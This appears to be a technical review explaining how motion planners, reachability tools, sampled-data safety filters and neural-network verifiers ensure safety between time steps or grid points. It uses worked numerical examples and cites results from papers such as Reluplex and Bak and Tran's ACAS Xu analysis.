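| One arm among thin branches | 39 of 56 | 0.3 min per target |
| Mobile robot reaching into a bookshelf | 88 of 114 | 1.8 min per target |

In a fourth task, a swarm of drones had to pass one another and an obstacle, which took 26 minutes to plan.

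The optimizer failed to arrive at the missing targets, rather than colliding on the way. It improves one trajectory step by step and can get stuck. Among the branches, it reached 39 of the 56 targets, only 16 of them directly and the other 23 by continuing from a neighbouring target it had already reached. The random planner PRM reached 46. On the bookshelf, where the robot had 11 degrees of freedom, PRM reached only 17 of 114 targets in four hours.

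Zhang and colleagues compared this method with the exchange method. On the two-arm task, this method took 5.5 minutes, while the exchange method took 33 minutes and 123 rounds. For the drones, the times were 30 minutes and nearly 12 hours, respectively. An exchange method solves a complete optimization problem in every round, while this one takes a single step between splits. The exchange method was more than ten times faster at a simpler task, settling bulky objects in a box, but it failed with eyeglasses, whose parts are so thin that the depth of an overlap isn't well defined.

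The guarantee holds only if L is valid. Zhang and colleagues calculate L as if the arm were fully stretched and every joint moved at top speed. On the mobile robot, L was on average 3.7 times too high for the link nearest the base and 7.8 times too high for the furthest one, which leads to many unnecessary splits. The method also needs a safe trajectory to start from, and it can't yet include equality constraints such as the equations of motion. A path can therefore be free of collisions but require forces that the motors can't produce.

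### Bounding a whole polynomial

Many planners build trajectories from polynomial pieces, and a polynomial has few enough coefficients to bound all at once. A polynomial of degree n on the interval from 0 to 1 can be written as

p(t) = β₀b₀(t) + β₁b₁(t) + … + βₙbₙ(t)

where bⱼ(t) is the binomial coefficient "n choose j" times tʲ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ʲ. These functions are never negative on the interval and always add up to 1, so p(t) is a weighted average of the numbers β₀ to βₙ, its *Bernstein coefficients*. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. If all the coefficients are zero or more, so is p at every instant.

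For a cubic a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³, the coefficients are

- β₀ = a₀
- β₁ = a₀ + a₁/3
- β₂ = a₀ + 2a₁/3 + a₂/3
- β₃ = a₀ + a₁ + a₂ + a₃

For example, the clearance h(t) = 2.5 − 9t + 12t² − 4t³, in centimetres, has Bernstein coefficients 2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. One is negative, so the test is inconclusive. The motion is still safe, because the lowest clearance is 0.5 cm, at t = 0.5.

Splitting the interval tightens the bound, and repeated averaging gives the new coefficients. For a split in the middle, averaging each neighbouring pair of coefficients gives 1, 0 and 1. Averaging those gives 0.5 and 0.5, and a last average gives 0.5. The left half's coefficients are 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which are the first numbers in each row, starting with the row of original coefficients. The right half's are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which are the last numbers in each row, read from the bottom up. None is below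 0.5, so the bound now equals the true minimum.

The position of the split matters. If the split is at t = 0.25, the lowest coefficient is 0. That still proves the motion safe, but an optimizer would treat the robot as already touching the obstacle and leave half a centimetre of clearance unused.

In *Tight Bounds on Polynomials and Its Application to Dynamic Optimization Problems*, Vila, Kerrigan and Bruce (2024) let the optimizer adjust the boundaries between polynomial pieces along with the trajectory. They prove that if a polynomial only rises or only falls, finitely many pieces are enough to make the bounds exact. They tested this on two standard problems, including swinging up a pole attached to a cart that must stay on a short track. Constraining only sample points gave the lowest objective values but broke the limits, even with higher-degree polynomials. Bernstein bounds on fixed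 pieces kept the trajectories within the limits but gave much higher objective values. Making the boundaries movable still kept the trajectories within the limits and reduced the relative objective value by up to a factor of ten.

Movable boundaries make the problem non-convex, even when the equations of motion are linear, so the solver may miss the best solution. If the boundaries can move too freely, some pieces become long and follow the equations of motion less accurately. The bound applies only to the polynomial, so the real vehicle may still violate the constraint if the polynomial doesn't follow those equations closely.

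The clearance also has to be a polynomial. For limits on position or motor force it often is, but the distance from a jointed arm to a shelf isn't. Vila and colleagues suggest introducing a polynomial set equal to the more complicated quantity, and bounding the polynomial instead. Their program enforces this equality only at sample points, so between them the true clearance can differ from the polynomial and the constraint can again be violated.

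### Guarantee, speed and conservatism

All five methods can keep a trajectory safe between nodes, under different conditions:

| Method | Condition for safety at every instant | Main cost | Safe motions it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | The search finds the worst instant, and a margin covers the tolerance | A full solution in every round | Few |
| Convex hull | A margin covers the arcs of turning links | One distance calculation per link, obstacle and step | Some, when links turn far in one step |
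| Integral | The integrator misses nothing, and a margin covers ε | Integrating an extra state | Few |
| Subdivision | The start is safe and the speed bound is valid | Many intervals near obstacles | Fewer with each split |
| Polynomial bounds | The clearance is a polynomial that matches the real motion | More constraints, or movable boundaries | Many, unless the boundaries are well placed |

The integral method has the best reported combination of speed and low conservatism, and researchers have adopted it widely. Kim, Kamath and colleagues (2024) use it in *Six-Degree-of-Freedom Aircraft Landing Trajectory Planning with Runway Alignment* to plan approaches of about ten minutes from up to 70 km away. *A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* adapts it to several vehicles that each pursue their own goal. *Successive Convexification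 for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) extends it to rules about the order and timing of events, such as a requirement that a vehicle slow down whenever it is near an obstacle.

States and colleagues tested the method on problems where staying close to a limit improves the plan. In one simulation, a drone uses its distance from a moving car to estimate the car's position, and must stay at least 1 m away. With five nodes over ten seconds, a standard solver produced a trajectory that violated constraints between nodes, while the integral method satisfied them throughout.

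Hayner and colleagues compared OpenSCvx with four programs that use mesh refinement. The task was to minimize an objective function while steering a quantity that must never become negative. Each program predicted the objective value of its solution, and a separate simulation then computed the actual value.

| Program | Average time (s) | Predicted cost | Simulated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSCvx | 1.21 | 3.890 | 3.890 |
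| GPOPS-II | 0.75 | 3.362 | 3.351 |
| ICLOCS2 | 1.90 | 3.362 | 3.277 |
| MAPTOR | 10.54 | 3.362 | 4.556 |
| PSOPT | 17.14 | 3.362 | 3.361 |

OpenSCvx had essentially no constraint violation and the most accurate prediction, but its predicted cost was 16% higher than the others'. Hayner and colleagues attribute this to its fixed number of nodes, since the other programs add nodes where the solution changes quickly. Refining the nodes might therefore remove some of the extra cost, which isn't due only to obeying the constraint.

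The integral method takes tens of milliseconds and subdivision takes several minutes. These times come from different problems and computers, but the gap is large enough to guide a choice. Subdivision is too slow for a lander that has to replan during its descent. It is practical for a factory arm that repeats one motion all year, and it gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on where an integrator takes its samples. For an arm that needs new plans more often, a planner could use the integral method and then run the adaptive distance test once on the finished path.

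## How do reachability analysis and safety filters cover the time between steps?

The optimizers in the last section protect one planned trajectory. A real machine may start slightly off its plan, and wind or a changing load can disturb its motion. *Reachability analysis* therefore covers every trajectory the machine could follow. The *reachable set* at an instant contains every state the system could be in at that time, and the reachable set over an interval contains every state it could pass through during the interval.

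Reachability analysis covers the time between steps only if it computes the set of states reachable over the whole interval. Suppose a point moves round a circle of radius 1 m at 1 radian per second, and a wall stands 0.98 m to the right of the centre. With steps of 0.5 seconds, the point can be 0.25 radians below the horizontal at one step and 0.25 radians above it at the next. The point is 11 mm short of the wall at both steps but 20 mm inside it halfway between. The reachable set over the interval therefore overlaps the wall, even though the sets at the two steps miss it.

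### Enclosing one step

Programs usually can't calculate the exact reachable set over an interval, so they calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set avoids the unsafe region, the system is safe throughout the interval. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive.

The calculation is simplest for a *linear system*, x′ = Ax, in which a matrix A turns the current state x into its rate of change. Another matrix, Φ = e^(AD), moves any state forward by one time step D. Starting from a set X of possible initial states, the program does the following:

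1. Multiply every state in X by Φ. This gives ΦX, the exact reachable set at time D.
2. Take the convex hull of X and ΦX, which contains the straight line from each initial state to its position one step later.
3. Enlarge the hull by a distance r in every direction, so that it also contains the curves that the system really follows. Call the result Ω₀.
4. Multiply Ω₀ by Φ to cover the second step, multiply again to cover the third, and so on.

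The later steps need no further enlargement, because a system in the middle of its second step was in Ω₀ exactly D seconds earlier.

Girard (2005), in *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes*, introduced a formula for the enlargement:

r = (e^(D‖A‖) − 1 − D‖A‖) · R

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a state, and R is the greatest distance of any initial state from the origin. To see where the formula comes from, write the state after s seconds as a series, x + sAx + s²A²x/2 + s³A³x/6 + …, and compare it with the straight line between the states at 0 and D. The first two terms are the same for both. After that, the terms containing Aⁱ differ by

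s(Dⁱ⁻¹ − sⁱ⁻¹)Aⁱx / i!

which is never longer than (D‖A‖)ⁱR/i!. Adding up these limits from i = 2 onwards gives r.

For the circling point, ‖A‖ and R are both 1, so r = e^0.5 − 1.5 ≈ 0.149. The arc bulges at most 1 − cos 0.25 ≈ 0.031 beyond its chord, so the enlargement is safe but almost five times as large as it needs to be. Most of the excess comes from the i = 2 term, for which the formula uses D²/2. The term's true maximum is D²/8, reached halfway through the step.

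### Tighter enclosures

A later version of the method, described in JuliaReach's *Set propagation in dense time*, enlarges only ΦX before taking the hull, so the extra width grows from zero at the start of the step to r at the end. The hull still contains the curve because the difference between the curve and the line also starts at zero. For the circling point, the hull extends about 0.074 beyond the middle of the chord instead of 0.149.

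Another improvement is to use the whole matrix instead of the single number ‖A‖, as Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026) do in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*. If the circling point starts directly to the right of the centre, its acceleration points left, and their formula enlarges the end position by 0.128 to the left and right but only 0.021 up and down. JuliaReach's formula enlarges it by 0.149 in all four directions, which gives a box with about eight times the area.

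In *Conservative Time Discretization*, Forets and Schilling (2021) compared six methods of enclosing the first step. They found that the methods differ in how they trade accuracy against the amount of computation, and that the best choice depends on the system.

### How the excess accumulates

Multiplying Ω₀ by Φ also carries its excess forward. The excess shrinks in a system whose motion dies away and grows in an unstable one. For the circling point, the excess only rotates, so the hundredth set has no more of it than the first.

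Simplifying the sets along the way can be much worse. Suppose a program replaces each set with the smallest upright box around it before taking the next step. If the first set is a square, each half-second step multiplies the box's width by cos 0.5 + sin 0.5 ≈ 1.36. After 12 steps, just under one full turn, the box is 39 times as wide as the original square, although the real set has only rotated. Smaller steps make this worse because the program draws more boxes. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the box is 275 times as wide after 62 steps, again just under one turn.

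The error that accumulates when each set is calculated from a simplified version of the last is called the *wrapping effect*. *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs* (Le Guernic, 2006) presents an algorithm that avoids it by never using a simplified set to calculate the next one. According to Forets and Schilling, modern algorithms for linear systems no longer accumulate this error. Many of them represent sets as *zonotopes*, which are shapes, such as boxes and hexagons, made by adding line segments together. A rotated zonotope is still a zonotope, so the algorithm doesn't have to enclose it in a box.

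Disturbances such as wind make the shapes more complicated, because each step adds a new set of possible pushes. Programs may eventually have to replace the shapes with simpler, larger ones. Bjørn and colleagues give the example of a model with 270 variables for which one established algorithm was too imprecise to prove safety. They point out that smaller steps wouldn't necessarily have helped, because errors would have accumulated over more steps.

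Their own algorithm uses small steps only where it needs them. It starts with a large step and checks whether the enlarged set stays in the safe region. If not, it halves the step and tries again. After four steps without a reduction, it doubles the step. It also builds the enclosure for each large step from enclosures for smaller ones, which keeps the excess low. On a heat-flow model with 200 variables, the algorithm needed 28 steps, compared with 20,000 for a fixed-step method. On a model with 578 variables, it took 2.6 seconds, while the two fixed-step programs took 123 and 688. It can prove everything it could prove by using its smallest step throughout. But it calculates the sets only as precisely as one safety rule requires, so a user who changes the rule has to start again.

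### What it costs to cover the gaps

JuliaReach, a set of programs for reachability analysis, can calculate reachable sets either over the whole time span or only at the sample times. In the second mode, it does not enlarge any sets and assumes that any disturbance stays constant between samples. Comparing the two modes gives a rough idea of the extra burden of covering the time between samples.

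*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives results from a yearly competition, including JuliaReach's run times in both modes. One task was to prove that a point on a beam stays within a speed limit. The beam is fixed at one end and carries a load at the other that can vary by 1% in either direction. CORA, the other program in the competition, covered the whole time span, including between steps.

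| Variables in the model | JuliaReach, sample times only (s) | JuliaReach, whole time (s) | CORA, whole time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.08 | 1.99 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 70.0 | 5.38 |
| 2,000 | 6.53 | 869 | 67.79 |

For the largest model, JuliaReach took 133 times as long when it also covered the time between steps, mainly because it used steps about a thousand times smaller. When the load was uncertain but constant, it took 3.74 seconds with that coverage and 2.20 seconds without it, so most of the extra time came from loads that can change between samples. CORA's times show that a different algorithm can avoid much of this extra time.

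These programs are improving quickly. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Althoff, Forets and colleagues, 2025) reports no whole-time result from JuliaReach for the two larger beams with varying loads. The largest randomly generated system that year had 1,000 variables, and CORA took 396 seconds to check it. In 2026, CORA checked one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds, though the random problems differ from year to year.

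### Missed mode switches

Many machines switch modes at a threshold, as when a thermostat turns on a heater or a spacecraft goes from approach to docking. These machines are *hybrid systems*. Their state changes continuously within each mode, and the condition that triggers a switch is called a *guard*.

Suppose a safety valve opens at 10 bar and then stays open. If a simulator calculates a pressure of 9.8 bar at two successive steps but the pressure reaches 10.1 bar in between, the simulator doesn't open the valve, and its later calculations wrongly treat the valve as closed. This error can affect the rest of the simulation, whereas a missed collision between two waypoints may last only a few milliseconds.

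Simulators usually detect a switch by checking whether a quantity changes sign, here the pressure minus 10 bar. They can miss two crossings within one step, because the sign ends up unchanged. *Frequency Automata* (2025) describes several simulation methods that adjust the step size to handle an even number of crossings. The most flexible of these still fails when the path touches the guard without crossing it.

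The detector's tolerance can also cause a simulator to miss a crossing. *Hybrid Simulation Safety* (2017) shows a simulated ball whose bounces get lower and lower. The simulator registers each bounce slightly late, when the ball is already just below the ground. Eventually a bounce is too low to bring the ball back above the detector's tolerance. The simulator then registers no new crossing, and the ball falls through the ground.

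Computing a reachable set over the whole step avoids the double-crossing problem. *Computing Flowpipe of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems with Numerical Methods* (2013) describes a program that encloses each step and compares the enclosure with the guard. If the enclosure meets the guard but the states at both ends of the step don't, the system may have crossed the guard twice, or the enclosure may be too large. A smaller step can often settle the question. If it can't, a conservative program has to follow both the case where the system switched and the case where it didn't.

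Verification takes longer when the switching time is uncertain. In another task from the 2026 competition, a spacecraft approaches a target and may have to abort. CORA took 11 seconds to prove the manoeuvre safe when the abort came at exactly 120 minutes. It took 239 seconds when the abort could come at any time in the first 240 minutes, and JuliaReach has no reported result for that case.

### Gaps between states

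*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* works backwards from failure to calculate a value V(x) for each state x. V(x) is the lowest clearance the system will ever have when starting from x, under the best control and the worst disturbance. The state is safe if V(x) is zero or more. Because the calculation covers every possible control strategy, it can show the largest region in which a controller can guarantee safety.

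For most systems, a computer has to solve the equation for V on a grid of states and interpolate between them. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that suitable methods converge to the true V as the grid spacing and time step shrink to zero. At any fixed spacing, though, the calculated V can be too high, which can make an unsafe state look safe.

Suppose a robot on a rail can stop instantly, so that V is its current clearance. An obstacle 4 cm wide lies midway between two grid points 10 cm apart. V is 3 cm at both grid points, so linear interpolation gives 3 cm in the middle of the obstacle, where the true value is −2 cm. Linear interpolation overestimates V wherever its graph curves upwards, even if there is no thin obstacle.

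A finer grid quickly becomes too large. With 100 points per variable, a six-variable system needs a trillion values, or eight terabytes at the usual eight bytes each. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) compared two calculated boundaries that should coincide, using grids from 50 to 300 points along each of two axes. On the finest grid, the boundaries differed by at most 0.0017, less than the grid spacing. This is good evidence of convergence, but it doesn't show whether the calculated boundaries are on the safe side of the true one.

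The remedy is again a margin, and *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) suggests one based on the grid spacing and a Lipschitz constant. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) instead estimates V from random samples and calculates a bound E on the total error. It accepts a state as safe if the estimate is above E, rejects it if the estimate is below −E, and otherwise leaves it undecided. Because the samples are random, this guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

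*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) presents an algorithm that calculates sound bounds on V over whole grid cells, including the states between grid points, and tightens the bounds by splitting the cells. But the algorithm applies to systems that move in discrete steps, so someone who uses it for a real vehicle still has to account for the time between steps.

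Neural networks can replace the grid when there are too many variables, but their estimates of V can also be too high. *ConDR* (2026) trains a network towards a function slightly below the true V and proves that this function is conservative. The trained network only approximates the function, so the proof does not guarantee that the network's own estimates are conservative. In tests, the network misclassified fewer unsafe states than the alternatives.

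### Safety filters that act at intervals

Reachability analysis usually takes place before a machine starts moving. A *safety filter* works while the machine is running. It checks each command from the main controller and, if the command is unsafe, replaces it with the closest one that passes.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*. This is a clearance function h for which, in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies

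dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is zero at zero clearance and increases with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = ah, so the clearance may shrink no faster than ah. A machine that obeys this rule at every instant never reaches the obstacle, because its clearance after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−at).

A digital controller can't apply the rule at every instant. It measures the state, calculates a command and holds it for D seconds. Suppose a robot obeys velocity commands exactly and its main controller wants to drive straight at a wall. The filter allows a speed of ah, so after one hold the clearance is

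h − ahD = h(1 − aD)

With a = 5 per second, a robot 1 m from the wall may approach at 5 m/s. After 0.3 seconds at that speed, it would have travelled 1.5 m and be 0.5 m inside the wall. The command satisfied the rule when the filter checked it, but broke it almost immediately as the robot got closer.

In a simulation without a solid wall, the filter would now send the robot back out at 2.5 m/s. The clearances at successive steps would be 1, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125 m. A log that recorded only every second step would show 1, 0.25 and 0.0625 m, and the robot would seem to be approaching the wall smoothly.

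Holding each command for at most 1/a, or 0.2 seconds, solves the problem for this robot because its clearance changes at a constant rate during each hold. It can fail when the rate changes during a hold. Suppose a robot has to stay inside a circular fence with a radius of 5 m. It is right at the fence and drives along the tangent at 2 m/s. Its clearance is zero and isn't yet changing, so the filter accepts the command whatever the value of a. After 0.3 seconds the robot is 3.6 cm outside the fence.

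### Correcting for the hold

Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, require the command to satisfy the barrier condition in every state the system could reach under any allowed command before the next update. If the robot facing the wall has a top speed of 2 m/s, it can get 0.6 m closer in the 0.3 seconds between updates. The filter then limits its speed to 5(h − 0.6), so the robot can't move any closer once it is within 0.6 m of the wall.

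This is more cautious than necessary, because the robot will carry out only one command during the hold. Singletary and colleagues explain that checking only the states that this command leads to would allow better performance. But the condition would then not, in general, be linear in the command, which makes it harder to find a suitable command quickly. Near the edge of the safe region, there may be no command that passes. In that case, the filter uses a backup controller that steers the system to a smaller region known to be safe.

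Breeden and colleagues instead limit how far the clearance can bend during the hold. If dh/dt can fall by at most M per second, their condition becomes

dh/dt ≥ −γh/D + MD/2

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. To see why it works, start with a clearance h and look at the moment s seconds into the hold. The clearance is then at least h + s·(dh/dt) − Ms²/2. Putting in the condition turns this into

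(1 − γs/D)h + Ms(D − s)/2

Neither term can be negative during the hold, so the system stays safe until the next update, when the argument starts again.

With γ = 1, the filter stops the robot from getting any closer once the clearance falls to MD²/2. For the robot at the fence, M is about 0.8 m/s², which gives 3.6 cm, just enough to cover its overshoot. For the robot facing the wall, dh/dt is constant during each hold, so M is zero and the robot may drive right up to the wall. MD²/2 is four times the curvature margin for a planned path, because a planner can use the clearance at both ends of a gap, while a filter can use only the clearance at the start.

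Breeden and colleagues compared this condition with three others. One extends the idea of Singletary and colleagues and allows for the largest change over all the states the system could reach in one step. In one simulation, a spacecraft had to turn an instrument to a new direction without pointing it at the sun. The table gives the smallest margin that each condition could achieve, in units of h, which here combines the angle from the sun with the rate of turning.

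| Condition | Step 0.1 | Step 0.01 | Step 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Lipschitz condition | 9.8 | 0.23 | 0.021 |
| Improved Lipschitz condition | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Largest change over reachable states | 0.81 | 0.082 | 0.0082 |
| Second derivative | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

For small steps, the first three margins shrink in proportion to the step, like the speed margin, and the last shrinks with the square of the step, like the curvature margin. At a step of 0.1, the spacecraft turned away from its target under each of the first three conditions when it used one margin for the whole safe region. It reached the target under the second-derivative condition. It also reached the target under the second and third conditions when it recalculated their margins for its current state, which takes more computation during the flight.

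The second-derivative condition can be met only if the motors are strong enough. If the step is too long, the term MD/2 may require a faster retreat from the obstacle than any available command can produce.

### Oscillations between measurements

These corrections assume that the filter knows the machine's full state at each update. A sensor that measures only position doesn't provide that. Suppose a load hangs from a crane on a rope about 4 m long, so that it swings back and forth once every 4 seconds. A sensor reads its position every 2 seconds. If its sideways displacement is

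0.5 · sin(πt/2) metres

the load is exactly in the middle at every reading, and half a metre to one side or the other between readings. The readings would be the same for a load that wasn't moving at all, and for one swinging twice as far. A filter that relied on them would let the crane pass within 30 cm of a wall.

Measuring speed as well would reveal the swing, because the load moves fastest when it passes through the middle. In this case its speed there is almost 0.8 m/s.

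Researchers have also studied attacks that exploit this principle to move a machine between measurements while its readings look normal. Several defences against these attacks also help against some accidental oscillations.

One remedy is to measure more often. With a reading every second, the sensor detects the load half a metre from the middle. It would still miss an oscillation twice as fast, but at the same peak acceleration that oscillation would be only a quarter as large. A designer who knows the greatest possible acceleration can therefore measure often enough that any oscillation the sensor misses stays within the machine's existing clearance.

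Another option is to measure at irregular intervals. If the third reading comes at 4.6 seconds instead of 4, it shows the load 40 cm from the middle. The filter then has to use the longest possible interval as D when it calculates its margins, which makes it more cautious.

Engineers can also change the hold circuit, the part of the controller that maintains each command until the next one arrives. Most hold circuits keep the command constant, and some sequences of constant commands can make a machine move away and return to the same position before each measurement. If the circuit turns each command into a different shape, such as a strong pulse followed by a pause, the same sequence no longer returns the machine to that position by the next measurement, so the readings show the movement. This change doesn't reveal a swing that the wind started, and the pulses can make the machine's normal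 motion less smooth.

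## What does a grid of test inputs prove about a neural network?

Many control systems now include a neural network, and engineers often test it on a list of sample inputs. The networks in this section consist of layers of *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights and adds the results. It then applies an operation called ReLU, which passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

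The speed margin used between time steps also works between the points in a grid of test inputs. If the clearance h changes by at most L per unit of input and the grid points are s apart, a clearance of at least Ls/2 at every point guarantees safety over the whole range. For example, suppose a network recommends a drug dose from body weight and is tested every 10 kg. If L is 2 mg per kilogram, the margin is 10 mg.

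The smaller curvature margin doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because their outputs can have corners. Two neurons can produce a sharp V, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. If h(x) = 4|x| − 1, tests at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 both give 1, but h(0) = −1.

With several inputs, the middle of a grid cell is s/2 from the nearest grid points in every input. The margin is still Ls/2 if L limits how much h can change when all the inputs move by up to one unit. If L limits the change in h per unit of straight-line distance, the margin for n inputs is Ls√n/2, which is more than twice as large for five inputs.

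A grid with 100 values for each of five inputs has ten billion points, which would take just under three hours to check at a million tests a second. With ten inputs, it would take about three million years. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and the number of tests needed for even two values of each has 925 digits.

### Why the bounds are loose

A valid L can be calculated from a network's weights. The simplest way is to work out the most that each layer can enlarge a change in its inputs, then multiply the results. ReLU never enlarges a change, so the product is a safe bound. It is usually much too high, because the change that one layer enlarges most is rarely the one that the next layer enlarges most, and a neuron that outputs zero passes on no change.

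For example, take the network

h = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The network's first layer passes a change in x to each neuron by a factor of 1. The second layer adds the two neurons' changes, a factor of 2, so multiplying the factors gives a bound of 2. But only one neuron is on at a time, so h = 1.5 − |x| changes by at most 1 per unit of x, and the bound is double what it should be. If each of six layers doubled the bound in this way, it would be 64 times too high. The grid would then have to be 64 times finer along each input, which for five inputs means about a billion times as many tests.

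### Certificates learned from samples

Some networks serve as evidence that a machine is safe rather than controlling it. Researchers can train a network to act as a barrier function, like those in safety filters, or as a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that falls along every path until the machine reaches its target, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. The conditions that define these functions have to hold at every state, but training usually enforces them only at sampled states.

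The samples prove that a condition holds everywhere only if it holds at each sample with a margin of L times the distance to the farthest state that sample has to cover. L must bound how fast the value of the whole condition can change between states, and the condition can include the network's slope and the machine's motion as well as the network's output. A Lyapunov function stops falling at the target, so no fixed positive margin can hold close to it, and that region needs a separate argument.

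*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between programs that prove or refute rules about networks. One set of tasks contained 12 safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. Three programs settled all 12, proving six valid throughout the required range and refuting the other six.

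### A table squeezed into 45 networks

The most widely studied example in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance for a grid of situations and stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, and the networks take up less than 3 MB in total.

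Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. The five remaining inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

A network can agree with the table at every grid point and still give bad advice in between. The system operates at distances of up to 60,760 feet, so 100 evenly spaced distances would be more than 600 feet apart, and a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet. With 100 directions, neighbouring points at the edge of the range would be about 3,800 feet apart. A margin between the two best scores can't guarantee the right advice everywhere either, because those scores are equal wherever the advice changes.

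The network doesn't necessarily perform worse between grid points. The table has no entries there, and the network's smooth output can sometimes work better.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten rules for these networks over whole ranges of inputs. Every ReLU neuron is either on, passing its total through unchanged, or off. Once the program fixes every neuron's state, the network is linear, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input breaks the rule.

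Each network has 300 neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It first lets neurons break the ReLU rule, then corrects them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the same neuron has needed five corrections. It also calculates bounds on each neuron's total, which can show that the neuron never switches. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, these bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

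| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two rules) | Proved for all 42 |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (four rules) | Proved for the one network tested |
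| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted |

Katz and colleagues considered the 35 refutations acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The last refutation was a real error, an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

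### Rules for single decisions don't rule out collisions

Each of these rules concerns a single piece of advice. Whether the aircraft collide also depends on how the drone moves and what advice it gets a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole sequence:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network. The advice is then the same throughout a grid cell, so one test covers the cell.
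2. Divide all the collision states into cells.
3. For each cell and each possible last piece of advice, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
4. Keep only the earlier states in which the network would really have given that advice.
5. Go back another second, and continue until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the second case, there is a path from outside the system's range to a collision.
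6. Replay that path with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, use a finer grid.

The search covered drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200, and every direction and heading. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, a drone that followed advice instantly, and an intruder that flew in a straight line at constant speed. They started with about 1.27 million cells, each 500 feet wide. The program usually took less than a minute to find a collision, and the original networks failed in the same encounters.

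In one encounter, an intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The drone was flying at 114 feet per second and had already left the intruder's path. The system's advice turned it back toward that path, and the two came within 254 feet of each other, though they would not have collided without the advice.

In another, the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second, whereas no collision in 150 million random simulations of level flight involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second. In this case, the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction went from −180° to +180°, two ways of writing the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. Because of the jump, no finite L applies to the real direction, however smooth the network is.

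Most of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They then proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, using 3.7 million cells. The proof doesn't apply to the original networks, which can give different advice inside a cell. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, so it can miss one between checks. Two aircraft flying at each other at 1,200 feet per second each cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in 0.42 seconds. Bak and Tran point out that enlarging the sets, as in reachability analysis, could fix this.

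A manufacturer could build the rounding into the real system. The network would then behave like a large lookup table, and a finite number of tests would cover every input. Control usually gets slightly worse, because the system no longer distinguishes between states in the same cell.

### Replacing points with boxes

Most verifiers leave the network unchanged and calculate with whole ranges of inputs, called boxes. Suppose the earlier network, h = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), must never be negative for x between −1 and 1.

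1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. Each neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. If both outputs were 1, h would be −0.5. The calculation therefore places h between −0.5 and 1.5, and the test is inconclusive.

The two outputs can't both be 1, because one requires x = 1 and the other x = −1. The interval calculation doesn't account for this, but splitting the box at zero does. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so h is at least 0.5. The same bound holds on the other half, which proves the rule.

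The interval calculation gives a stronger guarantee than a grid test with the same two pieces because it accounts for one neuron being off in each half. Testing the middle of each half gives h = 1. With L = 2 and every input within 0.5 of a tested point, the margin is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the grid test guarantees only that h is at least zero.

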